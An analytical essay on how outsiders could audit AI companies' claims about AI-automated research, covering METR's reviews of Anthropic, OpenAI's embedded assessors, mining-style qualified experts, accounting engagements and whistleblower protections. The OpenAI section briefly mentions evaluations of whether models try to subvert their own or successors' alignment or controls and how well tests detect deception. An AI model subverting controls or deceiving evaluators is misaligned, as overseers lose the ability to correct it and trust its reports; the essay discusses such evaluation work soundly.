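Computing records are nearly as good. The software that assigns jobs to chips records which account launched each job, and the totals should match the company's computing bills. An auditor could therefore confirm what share of experimental computing went to jobs that agents launched. The auditor would have a harder time establishing that AI also chose those experiments, since a researcher may have suggested the idea earlier in a chat message.

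Payroll gives reliable figures for headcount and pay because accountants already check it. Data on how researchers spend their time is less reliable, since few salaried staff log their hours, and those who fill in a timesheet at the end of the week are partly guessing about the earlier days. An auditor can confirm a survey's question, the number of people asked and the arithmetic, but not that the answers are right.

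A controlled comparison, in which a company randomly allows or forbids AI on similar tasks, shows what happens without AI. An auditor could check that the assignment was random and that nobody held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which was a problem in METR's second trial. But the comparison covers individual tasks, not the company's overall progress.

| Figure | Evidence | What an auditor could confirm |
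|---|---|---|
| Code share | Repository and agent logs | The figure itself, under a stated definition |
| Output multiple | Repository records for both periods | The count, but not how useful the extra output is |
| Computing used by agents | Job records and computing bills | The figure itself |
| Staff estimates of speed-up | Survey questions and answers | That staff gave those answers |
| Speed-up on particular tasks | Randomized comparison | The result for those tasks |
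| Progress multiple | Benchmarks, spending records and interviews | The inputs, but not the pace without AI |

Watching a demonstration is no substitute for these records, as the Nate case suggests.

### A survey that METR checked

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was not close to automating AI research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

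METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The least alarming answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Anthropic asked the five people who first chose a more alarming answer to clarify what they meant, but did not ask people whose answers implied less risk. Four of the five then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

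METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them. It also agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use, but METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". Any auditor with the raw answers could have caught the miscount, but it took someone who knew the subject to notice that the question could not support the conclusion.

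The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, and did not cover Mythos Preview, the stronger model Anthropic had by then. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over a review of another part of its August risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

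### METR inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access to the data later in the year. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

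METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace, so the progress multiple is about 1.7 rather than 2. With the same 80% share, an acceleration of 1.3 gives a multiple of about 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 gives about 2.1. These figures all assume that AI helped little in the earlier period.

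An auditor could repeat part of this work by collecting the same benchmark scores and refitting the trend. The result would depend on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The 80% figure is much harder to audit. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and in informal polls they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

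Readers can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR.

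METR's access still revealed uncertainty that the public could not have found out about. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out this uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised the possibility that Anthropic had already met its threshold, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

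Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access") (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The team assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, which could include the risks of automated research. Certifying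 the code figures that Anthropic gives investors is a different job.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) correctly argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also argues that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify it under the independence rules for accountants. METR's record of independence is better than this criticism implies, since it has publicly disputed both Anthropic's survey and Anthropic's August wording.

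Anthropic's own rules rarely oblige it to accept an outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automation threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusion. Anthropic largely decides whether both conditions apply. In November it told investors it had met the threshold, but it based that claim on models it expected to build, so the first condition may not apply until one of those models exists. Williams and Freund warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework".

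### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

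The projects are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from the organization will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

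Neither project is meant to check how much research AI does or how much it speeds research up. Apollo Research might learn a lot about automation while studying models used internally, but its role doesn't include verifying claims such as OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

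### A named expert

Mining companies have a similar problem, because their value depends on underground deposits that investors can't see. In the 1990s Bre-X, a Canadian company, claimed to have found one of the world's largest gold deposits in Indonesia. An engineering firm had calculated the size of the deposit from Bre-X's data, but somebody had added gold to the samples. The shares collapsed in 1997. Canada then began requiring a "qualified person" to take responsibility for such estimates, and the SEC adopted a similar rule in 2018.

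Under the SEC's rule, a listed mining company can publish an estimate of its mineral resources only if a qualified person's work supports it. This expert needs at least five years of relevant experience and must belong to a recognized professional body that can discipline its members. For important mines, the expert signs a summary of the data, methods and assumptions, which the company files. The expert must also consent in writing to the company's use of the findings. If the estimate appears in a registration statement, that consent exposes the expert to liability under Section 11, though a reasonable investigation is a defense. The expert can be an employee if the company discloses it, and a specialist firm can sign in place of an individual.

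The rule would work well for a claim about the share of code written by AI. A software measurement specialist could define the figure, test the logs, sign a short report and agree to be named in the company's S-1. The specialist would have a strong reason to ask whether the count included scripts. Bre-X showed that an expert who relies on the company's data can be fooled, so the specialist should draw the sample directly from the repository.

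A progress multiple fits the rule less well, because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI the way a doubtful investor can pay somebody to drill another hole at a mine. The mining rules do handle uncertainty in a useful way. They divide resources into "measured", "indicated" and "inferred", from most to least certain, and a company can't convert an inferred resource into a reserve, the category for minerals it can mine profitably. By analogy, a code share could count as measured, a speed-up from a randomized trial as indicated, and a progress multiple as inferred. A company could then publish a progress multiple but not base a revenue forecast on it.

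AI research also has no professional body like those for geologists and mining engineers. Until one exists, a regulator would have to approve the experts itself or accept those that a trusted organization vouches for.

### What accountants could promise

An ordinary audit would not cover a figure for the share of a company's code that AI writes. Auditors read the rest of an annual report for conflicts with the financial statements but give no opinion on it. Before a stock sale, accountants also send the underwriters a "comfort letter" about certain figures, but those figures normally come from records covered by the company's financial controls. Those controls do not cover code logs.

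A company can hire accountants to do more. American standards offer three main kinds of engagement, which would apply to two of Example Labs' figures as follows:

| Engagement | What the accountants conclude | Code share of 88% | Progress multiple of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | The figure is fairly stated ("reasonable assurance") | Test the logging system and trace a large sample of lines | Probably impossible, for lack of evidence on the pace without AI |
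| Review | They found no sign that the figure needs a material change ("limited assurance") | Question staff and compare the figure with earlier quarters and AI use | Probably impossible for the same reason |
| Agreed-upon procedures | They list the steps they took and the results, without an opinion | Trace 400 lines and report how many AI wrote | Check the survey answers and repeat the calculation |

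The last cell could mislead people. Accountants could confirm that Example Labs' staff reported working 3.2 times as fast and that Greenblatt's formula turns 3.2 into 1.6, but not whether the staff were right or the formula suits the company. A reader who saw an accounting firm's name beside the number might think the firm had confirmed those things too, so the company should publish the firm's report in full or not mention it.

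A review would be a sensible start for the share of code attributed to AI, with an examination once the figure appears in a securities filing. The examination matters because a review relies heavily on what staff say. Reviewers might never trace any line of code to its source, and could miss an attribution tool that credits AI with files that ordinary software generated.

### Is there a standard to audit against?

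Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety that can be cleanly verified or falsified" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor who certifies a vague claim makes it look more credible but does little to verify it.

Cotra's objection is strong when applied to the risk of losing control of AI, which was Cotra's subject, but much weaker when applied to a count of code. Accountants can examine a figure without an official industry measure, as long as they have criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and visible to readers. A company's own published definition can meet that test. If two companies choose different definitions, both figures can pass an audit and still not be comparable, but a regulator can fix that later by choosing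 one definition. Mining followed roughly this path. Australia's industry had a common code for reporting resources in 1989, almost 30 years before the SEC adopted its rule.

A standard would help less with the progress multiple. It could specify the benchmarks, the baseline period and the statistical method, which would have reduced METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 to a single number. But Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so the choice of number would be a convention. The number would still be useful for spotting changes from year to year, as long as nobody mistook it for a measurement of what AI had caused.

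Access alone won't produce such conventions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. METR's redacted assessment is hard to repeat because another group would need the hidden data and Anthropic's permission.

### What an employee could do

A company can refuse an evaluator's request, but its own engineers can still see its internal dashboards. Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company sees a code share of 60% on a dashboard, a week after the annual report gave 80%. The engineer would first ask whether the two figures define code share differently, which might explain the gap.

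An engineer who suspects that a company's claims amount to securities fraud could tell a manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud internally. The engineer must also report to the SEC to be eligible for an award from the agency and for the stronger protection against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect a man who had complained only inside his company. If the engineer goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it considers an award. A lawyer can submit the tip so that the engineer stays anonymous.

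Sarbanes-Oxley generally wouldn't apply at an unlisted company, but the SEC program would if the false figure had helped to sell shares. California's general whistleblower law protects employees of private companies who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a supervisor or a government agency. SB 53 also requires large developers to give the safety staff it protects an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

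Some companies voluntarily go further. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of the policy to more than one person. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Any of the employees who received the August report could have compared its private and public wording.

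An SEC rule prohibits anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule covers any individual, so it should protect communications from an embedded evaluator as well as an employee. A METR researcher who found that a figure in an S-1 was false could tell the SEC, even if Anthropic had the right to redact it from METR's report.

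All of these channels require a violation to report. Suppose a privately held laboratory that isn't raising money writes in an essay for lawmakers that AI does half of its coding, when an engineer there knows the share is 95%. No investor has relied on the essay, and the claim isn't about catastrophic risk, so the SEC and California's attorney general would probably have no case. If the engineer told a journalist, California's whistleblower law generally wouldn't prevent the laboratory from firing them. If the law required the laboratory to tell a regulator how much of its coding AI does, a false figure would be a violation, and the engineer could report it with legal protection.
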